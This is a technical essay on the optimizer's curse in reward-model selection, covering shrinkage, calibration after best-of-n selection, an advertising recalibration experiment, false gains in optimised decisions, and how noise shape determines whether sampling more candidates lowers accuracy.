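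When choosing, the decision-maker knows the estimates but not the true values, so she needs calibration. A reader's comment on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* points to the passage where Smith and Winkler explain this, which they call "proper conditioning".

No estimate that contains any error can have both properties. If $V$ is unbiased, then $\mathbb{E}[\mu V]=\mathbb{E}[\mu^2]$. If it is calibrated, then $\mathbb{E}[\mu V]=\mathbb{E}[V^2]$. If both hold, the mean squared error is

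$$\mathbb{E}[(V-\mu)^2]=\mathbb{E}[V^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\mu V]+\mathbb{E}[\mu^2]=0,$$

and the estimate is always exactly right.

Both kinds of estimate occur in work with reward models. Training a model to predict true values by minimising squared error pushes it towards calibration, because the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average true value given what the model can see. Success rates measured by sampling, like those of Park and colleagues for partial solutions, are unbiased. Suppose the true chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we sample four continuations of each partial solution. Partial solutions whose four continuations all succeed get an estimate of 1, but their true chance of success averages only 0.83. Choosing the partial solution with the highest success rate would therefore be subject to the optimizer's curse.

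### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to turn unbiased estimates into calibrated ones. This requires a prior, meaning a distribution of true values before anyone has estimated them. Let the prior be normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and let each estimate equal the true value plus normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Bayes' rule multiplies the density of the prior by the probability density of the estimate given the true value:

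$$p(\mu\mid V)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu-m)^2}{2\tau^2}-\frac{(V-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The exponent is quadratic in $\mu$, so the result is again a normal distribution, and its mean is the point where the exponent is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(\mu-m)/\tau^2=(V-\mu)/\sigma^2$, and solving for $\mu$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu\mid V]=\alpha V+(1-\alpha)\,m,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

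The weight $\alpha$ is the reliability from the previous formula. It lies between 0 and 1, so the adjusted estimate falls between the original estimate and the prior mean, which is why statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage. The adjusted estimate is calibrated but no longer unbiased. An option truly worth $\mu$ receives $\alpha\mu+(1-\alpha)m$ on average, which is too low when $\mu$ is above the prior mean $m$.

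To see that the disappointment disappears, write $\hat\mu_i$ for the average true value of option $i$ given all n estimates, and let the decision-maker choose the option $k$ with the highest $\hat\mu_i$. Once the estimates are known, $k$ is known too, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_k-\hat\mu_k\mid V_1,\dots,V_n]=\hat\mu_k-\hat\mu_k=0.$$

This is zero for every set of estimates, so it is also zero on average. The argument works for any prior, any distribution of errors and any $n$. But it requires each $\hat\mu_i$ to be right given everything that influences the choice, which is a stronger condition than low calibration error over a pool of outputs.

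The same reasoning shows that no other rule based on the same estimates does better than choosing $k$, the option with the highest $\hat\mu$. If another rule chooses option $j$, the average true value of its choices is the average of $\hat\mu_j$, which can't exceed the average of $\hat\mu_k$ because $\hat\mu_k$ is the highest every time. But when the noise is the same for all options, shrinkage keeps the estimates in the same order, so it corrects the forecast without changing the choice.

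### One hundred options with equal signal and noise

If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1, the estimates have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the largest of 100 estimates averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55. Since $\alpha$ is one half, the true value behind that estimate averages 1.77, and the rest is noise.

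| Options n | Winning estimate | Winner's true value | Overstatement | True value of the best option | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

Considering more options is still worthwhile here because the winner's true value keeps rising, but the amount by which its estimate overstates that value rises just as fast. Halving every estimate removes the overstatement in every row.

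The errors average zero over all the options, so checking the average error would not reveal a problem, but the ECE would. Options with an estimate of $V$ are worth $V/2$ on average, so the gap at each estimate is $|V|/2$ and the ECE is about 0.56. In the earlier example, where the error was confined to the top 1% of scores, the ECE was only 0.005. An optimizer's curse that comes from ordinary noise affects the whole score range, so a standard calibration test can detect it.

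### When the prior is wrong

The guarantee of zero disappointment assumes that the decision-maker's prior matches the real distribution of true values. Suppose she uses a weight $a$ where the correct one is $\alpha$, but has the right prior mean. Her adjusted estimate of the winner is then too high by

$$(a-\alpha)\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\;c_n.$$

In the example with 100 options, someone who believes the true values have a standard deviation of 2, when it is actually 1, uses a weight of 0.8 and still overstates the winner by 1.06. Someone who believes the standard deviation is 0.5 uses a weight of 0.2 and understates the winner by 1.06. Both errors grow with n, but the error from a wrong prior mean does not. If $m$ is too high by 1, the adjusted estimate is too high by 0.5, whether there are ten options or a thousand. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* predicts that priors will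 usually be too wide, because people spread out their beliefs when they know little. The correction then removes only part of the curse.

Ben-Haim asks where the distributions are supposed to come from. They can't be inferred from the variance of the estimates alone, which gives only the sum $\tau^2+\sigma^2$. A variance of 2 could come from signal and noise variances of 1 each, where the right weight is 0.5, or from a signal variance of 1.8 and a noise variance of 0.2, where it is 0.9. Independent repeat estimates of the same options would distinguish these cases, because only real differences would persist from one round to the next.

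A reward model may give an output the same wrong score every time, so someone who measured noise by rescoring would conclude that there was none. Arbuzov's formula therefore uses the variance of a score's whole error, including the part that stays the same when the same evaluator scores the output again. Measuring that part requires true values or a different evaluator.

Companies that run many experiments face the same problem when they launch the product changes with the best measured effects. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so when results are selected. A later version (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor reduced bias more than existing methods did, in simulations and in real tests at Meta,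 even when the model's assumptions were substantially wrong.

### When some estimates are noisier than others

Unequal noise is more serious because it affects which option gets chosen. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator comparing 30 programmes, whose true effects had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The estimation error had a standard deviation of 50 lives for 15 "grounded" programmes and 200 for 15 "speculative" ones. The speculative programmes were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate in 93% of 10,000 runs. Choosing the grounded programme with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the programme with the highest estimate overall.

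The shrinkage formula explains this result. Its weight is 0.8 for grounded programmes and 0.2 for speculative ones, so the best-looking of 15 grounded programmes saves about 155 lives on average, and the best-looking of 15 speculative ones about 78. When titotal multiplied each estimate by the weight for its type, a grounded programme ranked first 90% of the time, and this strategy saved more lives than any of the others. Using a single weight for all 30 programmes would not have changed their order.

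*Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, finds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to remove the winner's curse or minimise regret. If the noise is about equal across estimates, one common weight may be enough for an unbiased forecast of what the winner will deliver. Choosing better requires knowing which estimates are noisier, but an ordinary reward model gives each output a single score, with no indication of its likely error.

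## Does a calibrated score stay calibrated after selection?

In the last section, shrinkage removed the disappointment because each adjusted estimate was right given everything that influenced the choice. Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee this, so selection may favour the worse outputs among those with the same score. The chosen outputs that scored 0.9 might then be correct only 75% of the time, even though the score was perfectly calibrated before selection.

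### The survival condition

Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, give the exact condition under which this doesn't happen. They work on advertising at Microsoft, but their algebra applies to any scored items. Let $A$ be 1 if an output survives selection and 0 if it doesn't, and let $e = s - v$ be the error in its score, which is positive when the score is too high. (Somani and colleagues use the opposite sign.) Among survivors with score $s$, the average error is

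$$\mathbb{E}[e\mid A=1,S=s]=\mathbb{E}[e\mid S=s]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e,A\mid S=s)}{P(A=1\mid S=s)}.$$

The product $eA$ is zero for every output that isn't selected, so its average among outputs with a given score is $P(A=1)$ times the average error of the selected ones. Subtracting $P(A=1)$ times the average error of all outputs with that score gives the covariance of $e$ and $A$, and dividing that by $P(A=1)$ gives the formula.

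For a calibrated score, the first term on the right is zero at every $s$. The score therefore stays calibrated among survivors if and only if survival is uncorrelated with the remaining error at each score.

Somani and colleagues give an example with 1,000 candidates that all score about 0.10, of which 100 are good. A filter keeps 200 of them. A random 200 would include 20 good ones on average, but this filter uses other signals of quality and keeps 40 good ones. The kept candidates therefore have a success rate of 20%, about twice what their score predicts.

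A fixed threshold passes the test. If a developer keeps every output that scores above 0.8, then at any given score either all outputs are kept or none are, so $A$ doesn't vary and can't be correlated with anything. A threshold combined with a coin flip that ignores quality also passes. Selection can even use information besides the score, as long as the score already reflects it. If $s$ is the exact success rate given certain facts about an output, a filter that uses only those facts can't pick out the outputs whose scores are too high. Calibration breaks when the selection rule uses information about quality that the score leaves out.

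McMahan and Muralidharan (2012), in *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms*, had found a similar condition for search advertising, where an auction shows the ad with the highest product of bid and predicted click rate. Roughly, knowing the bid and the search query must not improve the prediction of the click rate. In one of their examples, two equally common queries have two ads each, and all four ads have the same prediction. The higher bidder has a true click rate of 20% on the first query and 10% on the second, so the winning ads average 15%, as do all four ads together. Then a fifth ad, with a different prediction and a much higher bid, wins the auction for the first query. The only one of the original four that still wins has a click rate of 10%, so the average for winning ads with the original prediction falls from 15% to 10%, even though those four ads haven't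 changed.

### Easy and hard prompts

Somani and colleagues list "top-k" selection among the score-only rules that preserve calibration. This is correct if all candidates come independently from one common pool, because the outputs each one competes with are then random. Best-of-n seems to use only the scores, but the competing outputs all answer the same prompt, so whether an output is selected depends partly on what kind of prompt it answers.

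Suppose half of all prompts are easy and half are hard, and a reward model gives only two scores.

| Prompt | Score | Share of that prompt's outputs | Fraction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 50% | 95% |
| Easy | 0.3 | 50% | 49% |
| Hard | 0.9 | 5% | 40% |
| Hard | 0.3 | 95% | 20% |

Pooled over both kinds of prompt, the fraction correct among outputs that score 0.9 is

$$\frac{0.50\times0.95+0.05\times0.40}{0.50+0.05}=0.90.$$

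The same calculation for the lower score gives exactly 0.30, so the ECE is zero.

With best-of-16 and random tie-breaking, an easy prompt almost always produces at least one output that scores 0.9. A hard prompt does so with probability $1-0.95^{16}$, or 56%. The fraction correct among winners that score 0.9 is therefore

$$\frac{1.00\times0.95+0.56\times0.40}{1.00+0.56}\approx0.75.$$

| n | Easy prompts whose winner scores 0.9 | Hard prompts whose winner scores 0.9 | Fraction correct among winners that score 0.9 |
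|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 90% |
| 4 | 94% | 19% | 86% |
| 16 | almost all | 56% | 75% |
| 64 | all | 96% | 68% |

The survival condition fails because an output that scores 0.9 is more likely to be selected on a hard prompt than on an easy one. On an easy prompt, it ties with seven or eight others on average and is selected about one time in eight. On a hard prompt, it ties with fewer than one other on average and is selected 70% of the time. Its score is 0.5 too high on hard prompts and 0.05 too low on easy ones, so survival and error are positively correlated.

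In this example, best-of-16 selection still raises accuracy from 46.5% to 63%, but the winners' average score is 0.77, which overstates their accuracy by about 0.14. The earlier bound of n × ECE doesn't apply to the pooled ECE of zero, because that bound assumed that all prompts share one response curve.

The scores of the other 15 outputs indicate which kind of prompt the winner came from, and someone who looks only at the winning score of 0.9 misses this. If only one of the 16 outputs scores 0.9, the prompt is almost certainly hard, and that output is correct 40% of the time. When three outputs score 0.9, the winner is correct 51% of the time. With four it is correct 85% of the time, and with five, 94%.

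The candidates for a single prompt are independent draws, so the other candidates' scores give no further information about a given output. A score that is calibrated separately on every prompt therefore stays calibrated after best-of-n. Pooled tests can't establish calibration on every prompt because they mix differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Pooled and within-prompt results can differ widely. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found a correlation between judge scores and reference labels of 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts.

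### Measurements on best-of-n winners

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *StartLux-Decision* using verifiers, models that estimate the probability that an answer is correct. When their 9-billion-parameter verifier gave individual answers a probability of 80–90%, 92% were correct. Among answers in the same range that had been selected as the highest-scored of 32, 78% were correct. The verifier was slightly underconfident about individual answers, and selection alone made it overconfident.

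They repeated the test with other verifiers and other answer-writing models, mostly on arithmetic and reasoning problems. After ordinary recalibration on individual answers, the verifier was overconfident about best-of-16 winners in 111 of 113 verifier-model pairings. The gap grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs.

Zhuang and colleagues also prove that accuracy at a fixed score can't rise with n under two conditions. Let $\theta$ be how easy a prompt is. Easier prompts must tend to get higher scores, and at any given score, answers to easier prompts must be correct at least as often. Among winners with score $s$, the weight on prompts of easiness $\theta$ is then proportional to

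$$h(\theta)\,f(s\mid\theta)\,F(s\mid\theta)^{n-1},$$

where $h(\theta)$ is how common such prompts are, $f$ is the density of their scores at $s$, and $F$ is the chance that a rival scores lower. Each extra draw multiplies the weight by $F$ again. Rivals on easy prompts score higher, so $F$ is smaller there, and every draw moves weight towards hard prompts, where a score of $s$ is less reliable. The effect would reverse if answers with the same score were more often correct on hard prompts.

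Their data are consistent with the second condition. They used the average score of the competing candidates as a proxy for how easy each prompt was, and divided the answers that scored 0.8–0.9 into three groups. Accuracy was 75.6% in the group with the lowest-scoring rivals, 93.4% in the middle group and 98.3% in the group with the highest-scoring rivals. The gap on unseen datasets ranged from 0.8 to 14.6 points before they added the average candidate score and n as inputs to the recalibration, and from −1.2 to 0.3 points afterward. This removed nearly all of the overconfidence, which supports the explanation that it comes from differences between prompts.

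The error matters most when a developer automatically accepts answers that score above a threshold. Zhuang and colleagues used individual answers to choose thresholds so that at most 5% of accepted answers would be wrong. After best-of-16, the error rate exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 pairings. Balaji (2026) found a similar result in *Certified by Abstention*, using thresholds based on much smaller samples of 67 to 158 maths problems per model. Under best-of-32, the error rate among accepted answers was 1.12 to 1.52 times the target in three of the four cases where the method produced a usable threshold.

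### Three sources of overstatement

The examples so far produce overstatement in different ways, and Somani and colleagues give a formula that separates them. Divide the score range into bins. Let $p_b$ be bin $b$'s share of all outputs and $e_b$ their average error, and let $p_b^A$ and $e_b^A$ be the same quantities for survivors. Then

$$\text{overstatement}=\underbrace{\sum_b p_b e_b}_{\text{inherited error}}+\underbrace{\sum_b (p_b^A-p_b)\,e_b}_{\text{composition shift}}+\underbrace{\sum_b p_b^A\,(e_b^A-e_b)}_{\text{residual shift}}.$$

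The three sums add up to $\sum_b p_b^A e_b^A$, the survivors' average error. Inherited error is the average error before selection. Composition shift arises because survivors are spread across the bins differently from outputs in general, often with more of them in bins where the error was already large. Residual shift arises within bins, when survivors are worse or better than other outputs with similar scores.

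Applied to three of the examples above, with very narrow bins, the formula gives the following.

| Example | Inherited error | Composition shift | Residual shift | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 0.5 too high in the top 1%, n = 64 | 0.005 | 0.232 | 0 | 0.237 |
| Highest of 100 noisy, unbiased estimates | 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| Easy and hard prompts, n = 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

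In the first two rows, a developer could find the problem in the relevant part of a reliability diagram and remove it by recalibrating on a large sample of outputs drawn before selection. Neither step would help in the third row, where the reliability diagram is already perfect. Correcting residual shift requires either labels for selected outputs or a score that includes the information the selection used.

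The three terms add up to the average error. Positive and negative errors can cancel in that average, so it can be small even when the selected outputs' scores are miscalibrated.

### An advertising system at Microsoft

Somani and colleagues applied this split to a large commercial system for search advertising. A relevance model estimates the probability that an ad is acceptable for a search query. Filters then remove some ads, and the rest go to an auction, which applies a quality threshold to the score and also uses its value in ranking. True values come from labels based on a written relevance standard. Because these labels don't depend on whether a user saw or clicked the ad, the researchers could measure calibration at every stage.

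In the two regions they studied, the ECE at the model's output was 156 and 185 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or about 0.016 and 0.019 on a 0-to-1 scale. After filtering, just before the auction, the same model's ECE was 784 and 809 basis points, or about 0.078 and 0.081. At the top of the score range, the fraction of acceptable ads was 6 to 24 percentage points lower than the scores implied.

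Sampling noise probably makes this increase look smaller than it was. The researchers sampled 25,000 labelled candidates per region at each stage and split them into 50 bins of 500. With success rates between 10% and 90%, a perfectly calibrated score would show an ECE of roughly 110 to 180 basis points by chance. The model's output may therefore have been close to perfectly calibrated, whereas 784 and 809 are far too large to be due to chance.

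Nearly all of the average error after filtering was residual shift. In percentage points, with positive numbers for scores that are too high:

| Region | Inherited error | Composition shift | Residual shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 7.0 | 7.8 |

(The rows don't sum exactly because of rounding.) Among ads with similar scores, the filters tended to keep the less relevant ones. Recalibrating the model's output couldn't have prevented this, since the scores there were already accurate.

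They tried to fix this by recalibrating the scores on only the ads that had passed selection. They fitted an isotonic regression, a non-decreasing step function from old scores to new ones, to about 500,000 labelled ads that had reached the auction stage in an earlier week. They then ran a randomised test for 20 days on 5% of search requests in the two regions. Half of the test used the original scores and half used the recalibrated ones, with the same model, filters and auction rules.

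| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE before the auction, original scores | 784 | 809 |
| ECE before the auction, recalibrated | 314 | 234 |
| ECE among ads shown, original scores | 633 | 711 |
| ECE among ads shown, recalibrated | 233 | 143 |
| Change in ad coverage | −3.1% | −9.2% |
| Change in click-through rate | +1.0% | +2.0% |
| Change in quick returns to the results page | −1.2% | −2.4% |
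| Change in revenue measure (RPM) | +0.2% | −0.1% |

Recalibration cut the ECE by 60% and 71% before the auction and by 63% and 80% among the ads that users saw. The changes in revenue were not statistically significant. Users clicked on a slightly larger share of ads and were less likely to return quickly to the results page, which the researchers treat as a sign of dissatisfaction.

Ad coverage fell because the inflated scores came down but the quality thresholds didn't change, so fewer ads passed. Somani and colleagues say the removed ads were mainly defective. Part of the improvement in clicks may have come from showing fewer ads, and raising the threshold on the original scores might have achieved some of it too. The test had no group with a higher threshold, so the evidence that recalibrating on survivors fixes the scores is much stronger than the evidence that it is the best way to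 improve the advertising.

Unlike best-of-n, the auction uses the size of the scores as well as their order, so recalibration changed which ads users saw. McMahan and Muralidharan had pointed out that recalibrating can change which ads are selected and so make the new calibration outdated.

To check that extra information in the filter was the cause, the researchers simulated selection on two public datasets. They trained one model to predict clicks, calibrated it, and used a second model to decide which 10% of impressions to keep. On the Criteo advertising dataset, when both models saw the same features, selection moved the average gap between score and outcome by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. When the second model also saw features withheld from the first, the gap moved by 6.8 points in one direction or 7.7 in the other, depending on whether it kept the impressions it rated highest or lowest.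 On KuaiRand, a dataset of short videos, the gap moved by less than a point in every case, even when the second model had extra features. Extra information in the selection rule can therefore cause a large shift, but the size of the shift has to be measured for each system.

### Accurate models that promise false gains

Somani and colleagues could label the selected ads, but often the true values of the chosen options are unknown because nobody has tried them yet. For example, a hospital with a new rule for assigning treatments has records only of what happened under the old rule. Researchers commonly fit a model to the old records, use it to find better decisions, and report the gain the model predicts for those decisions.

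Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, surveyed how often papers use a model's predictions to measure the gains from optimised decisions. They searched ten years of *Management Science*, screened 875 titles and abstracts with a language model, and read the 111 papers that seemed relevant. Of these, 55 estimated a model, optimised decisions with it and reported an improvement. All but two of the 55 measured the improvement with a model's predictions, and 35 used the same model to choose decisions and to evaluate them. As justification, 25 cited the model's accuracy, 19 its stability when refitted and 7 its calibration. Nine gave confidence intervals, none of which accounted for the optimisation. The survey counts papers that used a method prone to overstatement and doesn't estimate how many of the reported gains were false.

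Bastani and colleagues then built two cases in which a model passes the usual checks but predicts a gain that doesn't exist. In the first, the treatment is a dose between 0 and 1. The benefit rises steadily to a peak of 1 at a dose of, say, 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. The data are unlimited and cover all doses equally. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin and gets a slope of 0.995, with a mean squared error of only 0.0033. Because the line keeps rising, the analyst chooses a dose of 1 and expects a benefit of 0.995, but the actual benefit is zero.

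The line's ECE is about 0.012, and much of its error lies in the top 1% of predictions, where the average prediction is 0.99 and the average benefit is about 0.5. This is the same kind of composition shift as in the earlier example with an error in the top 1% of scores. A reliability diagram with a separate bin for the top 1% would have shown the gap between prediction and benefit.

The second case is harder to detect. Refugees can go to location A or location B, and a personal characteristic $x$, which averages zero, determines how well they do. The expected outcome is $bx$ at both locations, where $b$ is positive, so no assignment is better than another. In the past, almost everyone went to B. The analyst's model allows $x$ to have one effect everywhere and an additional effect at B. With hardly any records from A, the analyst can tell that the two effects add up to $b$ but can barely tell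 how to divide that total between them. The analyst uses ridge regression, a standard method that keeps coefficients small, and it splits the total evenly. The model then correctly predicts $bx$ at B but wrongly predicts $bx/2$ at A.

When $x$ is negative, meaning below average, $bx/2$ is higher than $bx$, so the model assigns every such refugee to A. The predicted average gain is about $0.2b$ per refugee, but the true gain is zero. The model's error on past records is tiny because nearly all of them come from B, where its predictions are right.

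This is mainly residual shift. In the records, almost everyone with a prediction of $-0.5b$ had $x=-0.5$, went to B and did as predicted, so this score would pass a calibration test on past records. After optimisation, everyone with that prediction has $x=-1$, goes to A and has an expected outcome of $-b$.

### Why sample splitting does not help

Sample splitting means choosing decisions with a model fitted to one half of the data and evaluating them with a model fitted to the other half. A second estimate removes the disappointment if it is independent and unbiased (see the last section). Splitting the data provides the independence, but it doesn't make the second model unbiased.

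The evaluating model's prediction exceeds the true average outcome by $r(x,t)$ when person $x$ gets treatment $t$. The overstatement is the average of $r$ over the decisions the first model chose. In both cases above, $r$ comes from the method, not from random noise. Any large sample of doses gives a line with slope 0.995, and any large sample of refugees makes ridge regression halve the effect. The second model therefore has the same errors as the first and appears to confirm the false gain. For the same reason, refitting on random resamples of the data makes the result look stable even though it is wrong.

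The same limit applies to checking best-of-n winners with a second reward model. If the second model was trained on a fresh set of comparisons, its chance errors will be independent of the first model's. But if both models overrate long answers, for example, the second will also overrate the winners.

### The refugee-matching simulation

In 2018, Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues proposed that resettlement agencies assign refugees to the places where a model predicts they are most likely to find work. Their paper and a related one reported predicted employment gains of 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues tested a realistic version of the problem by simulating resettlement in the United States, with 43 locations and refugees whose characteristics matched published figures. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal component and a location component. Because the two didn't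 interact and every location was filled to capacity, no assignment could change the expected employment rate.

In each run, the researchers trained a model on 33,000 simulated refugees and used it to assign 1,000 more. With the gradient-boosted trees of the original work, the predicted gain was around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Two other kinds of model also predicted gains, though smaller ones. Evaluating the assignments with models fitted to resampled data reduced the false gain for the boosted trees but left it large, and didn't reduce it at all for a regularised logistic regression. It removed most of the false gain for a type of random forest, but the same approach produced sizeable errors in other versions of the simulation.

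They say this shows only that the evaluation would have produced a large estimated gain whether or not the original assignments were effective. Inverse probability weighting is an alternative that doesn't use the model's predictions. It uses only the refugees whom the agency happened to send to the location the algorithm would have chosen, and gives more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. This was unbiased in the simulation, but with 43 locations few refugees matched, so the estimates were too noisy to be of much use.

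Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied with such estimates from the real data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. Employment in the original evaluation sample was 33.7%, and the model predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points. Inverse probability weighting gave a gain of 14.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 28.8), and a method that combines weighting with the model's predictions gave 9.6 points (−4.5 to 23.6). On newer data, the model predicted gains of 6.5 to 8.4 points, while weighting gave gains of 1.6 to 17.8 points, depending on the details.

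Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. They suggest that regularisation, which pulls predictions towards the average, may have made their models understate the differences between locations, which would offset the optimism from choosing the best predictions. The estimates are positive in every variant, which counts against the real gain being zero, as it was in the simulation. But their intervals are too wide to rule out a substantial overstatement. A true gain half as large as originally predicted would fit these data about as well.

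## When does sampling more candidates make the chosen output worse?

Overstatement often grows with n even as the chosen outputs improve. In the earlier example of noisy, unbiased estimates, overstatement and the winner's true value rose equally fast. A decline in true value is a separate problem, which occurred in the example where scores were 0.5 too high in the top 1%.

The winner's average score never falls as the number of candidates n grows, so if its average true value falls, the score must be overstating that value by more. But overstatement can also grow while true value rises, so growing overstatement alone is no reason to draw fewer candidates. Whether true value can fall depends on the response curve Q(u), the average true value of outputs at score rank u.

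### What one more draw changes

Suppose we have drawn n outputs and draw one more. The choice changes only if the new output outscores the current winner, and the average change in true value is then the difference in Q between their ranks. A given rank u lies between the old winner and the new one if all n earlier draws rank below u, which has probability $u^n$, and the new draw ranks above it, which has probability $1-u$. Adding up the changes in Q over all ranks gives an identity that Gui and colleagues prove:

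$$V(n+1)-V(n)=\int_0^1 u^n(1-u)\,dQ(u),$$

where $V(n)$ is the winner's average true value, as before, and $dQ(u)$ is the change in Q over a tiny step in rank. The weight $u^n(1-u)$ is never negative, so if Q never falls, an extra draw never lowers $V(n)$. The weight is largest at $u=n/(n+1)$. Going from 9 draws to 10 therefore depends mostly on how Q changes around the 90th percentile of scores, and going from 99 to 100 on how it changes around the 99th.

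Gui and colleagues also prove that $V(n)$ has no more turning points than Q. In the simplest case, Q rises up to some rank and falls above it. Each extra draw multiplies the weight at rank u by u, so weights shrink more slowly at higher ranks, and the falling part counts for relatively more with every draw. Once an extra draw doesn't help, no later draw will, so a developer can stop there. This rule is less safe for an average over many prompts, because the average of several single-peaked curves can have more than one peak.

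In the example with the error in the top 1%, Q rises with rank, drops by 0.5 at the 99th percentile and then rises again. The identity gives

$$V(n+1)-V(n)=\frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)}-0.005\times0.99^n.$$

The winner's true value peaks at 0.868 when n = 14, falls to 0.499 at n = 805, and then rises slowly towards 0.5. Both Q and $V(n)$ have two turning points.

A drop in Q doesn't always make $V(n)$ fall. If Q is 0.5 in the bottom 40% of ranks, 0.4 in the next 10% and 0.8 in the top half, $V(n)$ never falls, because the rise from 0.4 to 0.8 always outweighs the drop from 0.5 to 0.4.

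If a score is calibrated on every prompt, sampling more candidates can't lower accuracy, because Q(u) equals the score at rank u, which never falls as u rises. A pooled ECE of zero doesn't rule out a decline. Suppose every output on easy prompts scores 0.9 and 99% of them are correct. On hard prompts, 10% of outputs score 0.9 and are all wrong, while the other 90% score 0.1 and are correct 10% of the time. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, 90% of all outputs scoring 0.9 are correct and 10% of those scoring 0.1 are correct, so pooled ECE is zero. But as n grows from 1, accuracy on hard prompts falls from 9% toward zero, and overall accuracy falls from 54% toward 49.5%.

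### High values and large errors

An output can get a very high score because it is very good or because its score contains a large error. Whether Q starts to fall depends on which explanation becomes more likely as scores get more extreme. Gui and colleagues analyze this for scores equal to the true value plus random noise, where the noise is independent of the true value and the true value has an upper limit.

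Take answers that are worth 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect. A correct answer with score $s$ must have had an error of $s-1$, and an incorrect one an error of $s$. If $p$ is the probability density of the noise, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid s)}{P(\text{incorrect}\mid s)}=\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{incorrect})}+\log\frac{p(s-1)}{p(s)}.$$

The last term measures how much more likely an error of $s-1$ is than an error of $s$. The table gives the resulting chance that an answer is correct when half of all answers are, for three kinds of noise. The Gaussian (normal) noise has a standard deviation of 1. The density of Laplace noise falls exponentially on both sides of zero, here with scale 1. Student-t noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under either of the others. (It has 3 degrees of freedom here, and fewer degrees of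 freedom would make large errors more common still.)

| Score | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise | Student-t noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost certain | 73% | 51% |

With Gaussian noise, an error of 10 is thousands of times less likely than an error of 9, so an answer that scores 10 is almost certainly correct. With Laplace noise, an error of $s$ is always $e$ times (about 2.7 times) less likely than an error of $s-1$, whatever the score, so raising the score further does not strengthen the evidence that the answer is correct. With Student-t noise, an error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence that the answer is correct.

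Gui and colleagues turn this into a general result. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which $\log p$ falls at very large errors. As n grows, the winner's average true value approaches

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[v\,e^{\lambda v}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda v}]},$$

where $v$ is the true value of an output from the base policy. For Gaussian noise $\lambda$ is infinite, and the limit is the highest possible true value. Laplace noise with scale $b$ has $\lambda=1/b$, which gives a plateau between the base policy's average and the maximum. In the example above the plateau is 73%, and it would be 62% if the noise were twice as large. For heavy-tailed noise $\lambda$ is zero, so the limit is the base policy's average, and the benefit of selection eventually disappears.

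Under Gaussian or Laplace noise, $V(n)$ never falls as $n$ grows, however the true values are distributed. But under Gaussian noise, the gains can be very slow. If true values are spread evenly up to their maximum, the shortfall from that maximum eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, so halving it requires raising $n$ to the fourth power.

Under heavy-tailed noise, if any n does better than a random draw, some finite n is best. With the Student-t noise in the table, the best n is 11. The decline after that is slow. Accuracy is about 66% at n = 100, 58% at 1,000 and 52% at 100,000. The best n falls to 5 with 1 degree of freedom and rises to between 22 and 24 with 5. Adding even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors to Gaussian noise leads to the same eventual return to the average, because nearly all of the most extreme scores then come from that share. (Heavy tails also matter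 for training under a KL penalty, which the next section covers.)

### When bad outputs have noisier scores

Gaussian noise is safe only if it is equally large for good and bad outputs. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for incorrect ones. The reward model then scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 71% of the time. Among answers that score 2, 69% are correct, but this falls to 37% at a score of 4 and 2% at a score of 6.

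| n | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the winner | 50% | 61% | 65% | 61% | 50% | 35% |

By n = 64, the top-scored answer is no better than a random one, and with more samples it is worse. Accuracy would fall to zero if n grew without limit. That is worse than under heavy-tailed noise that is equally large for all outputs, where accuracy would approach the base policy's average.

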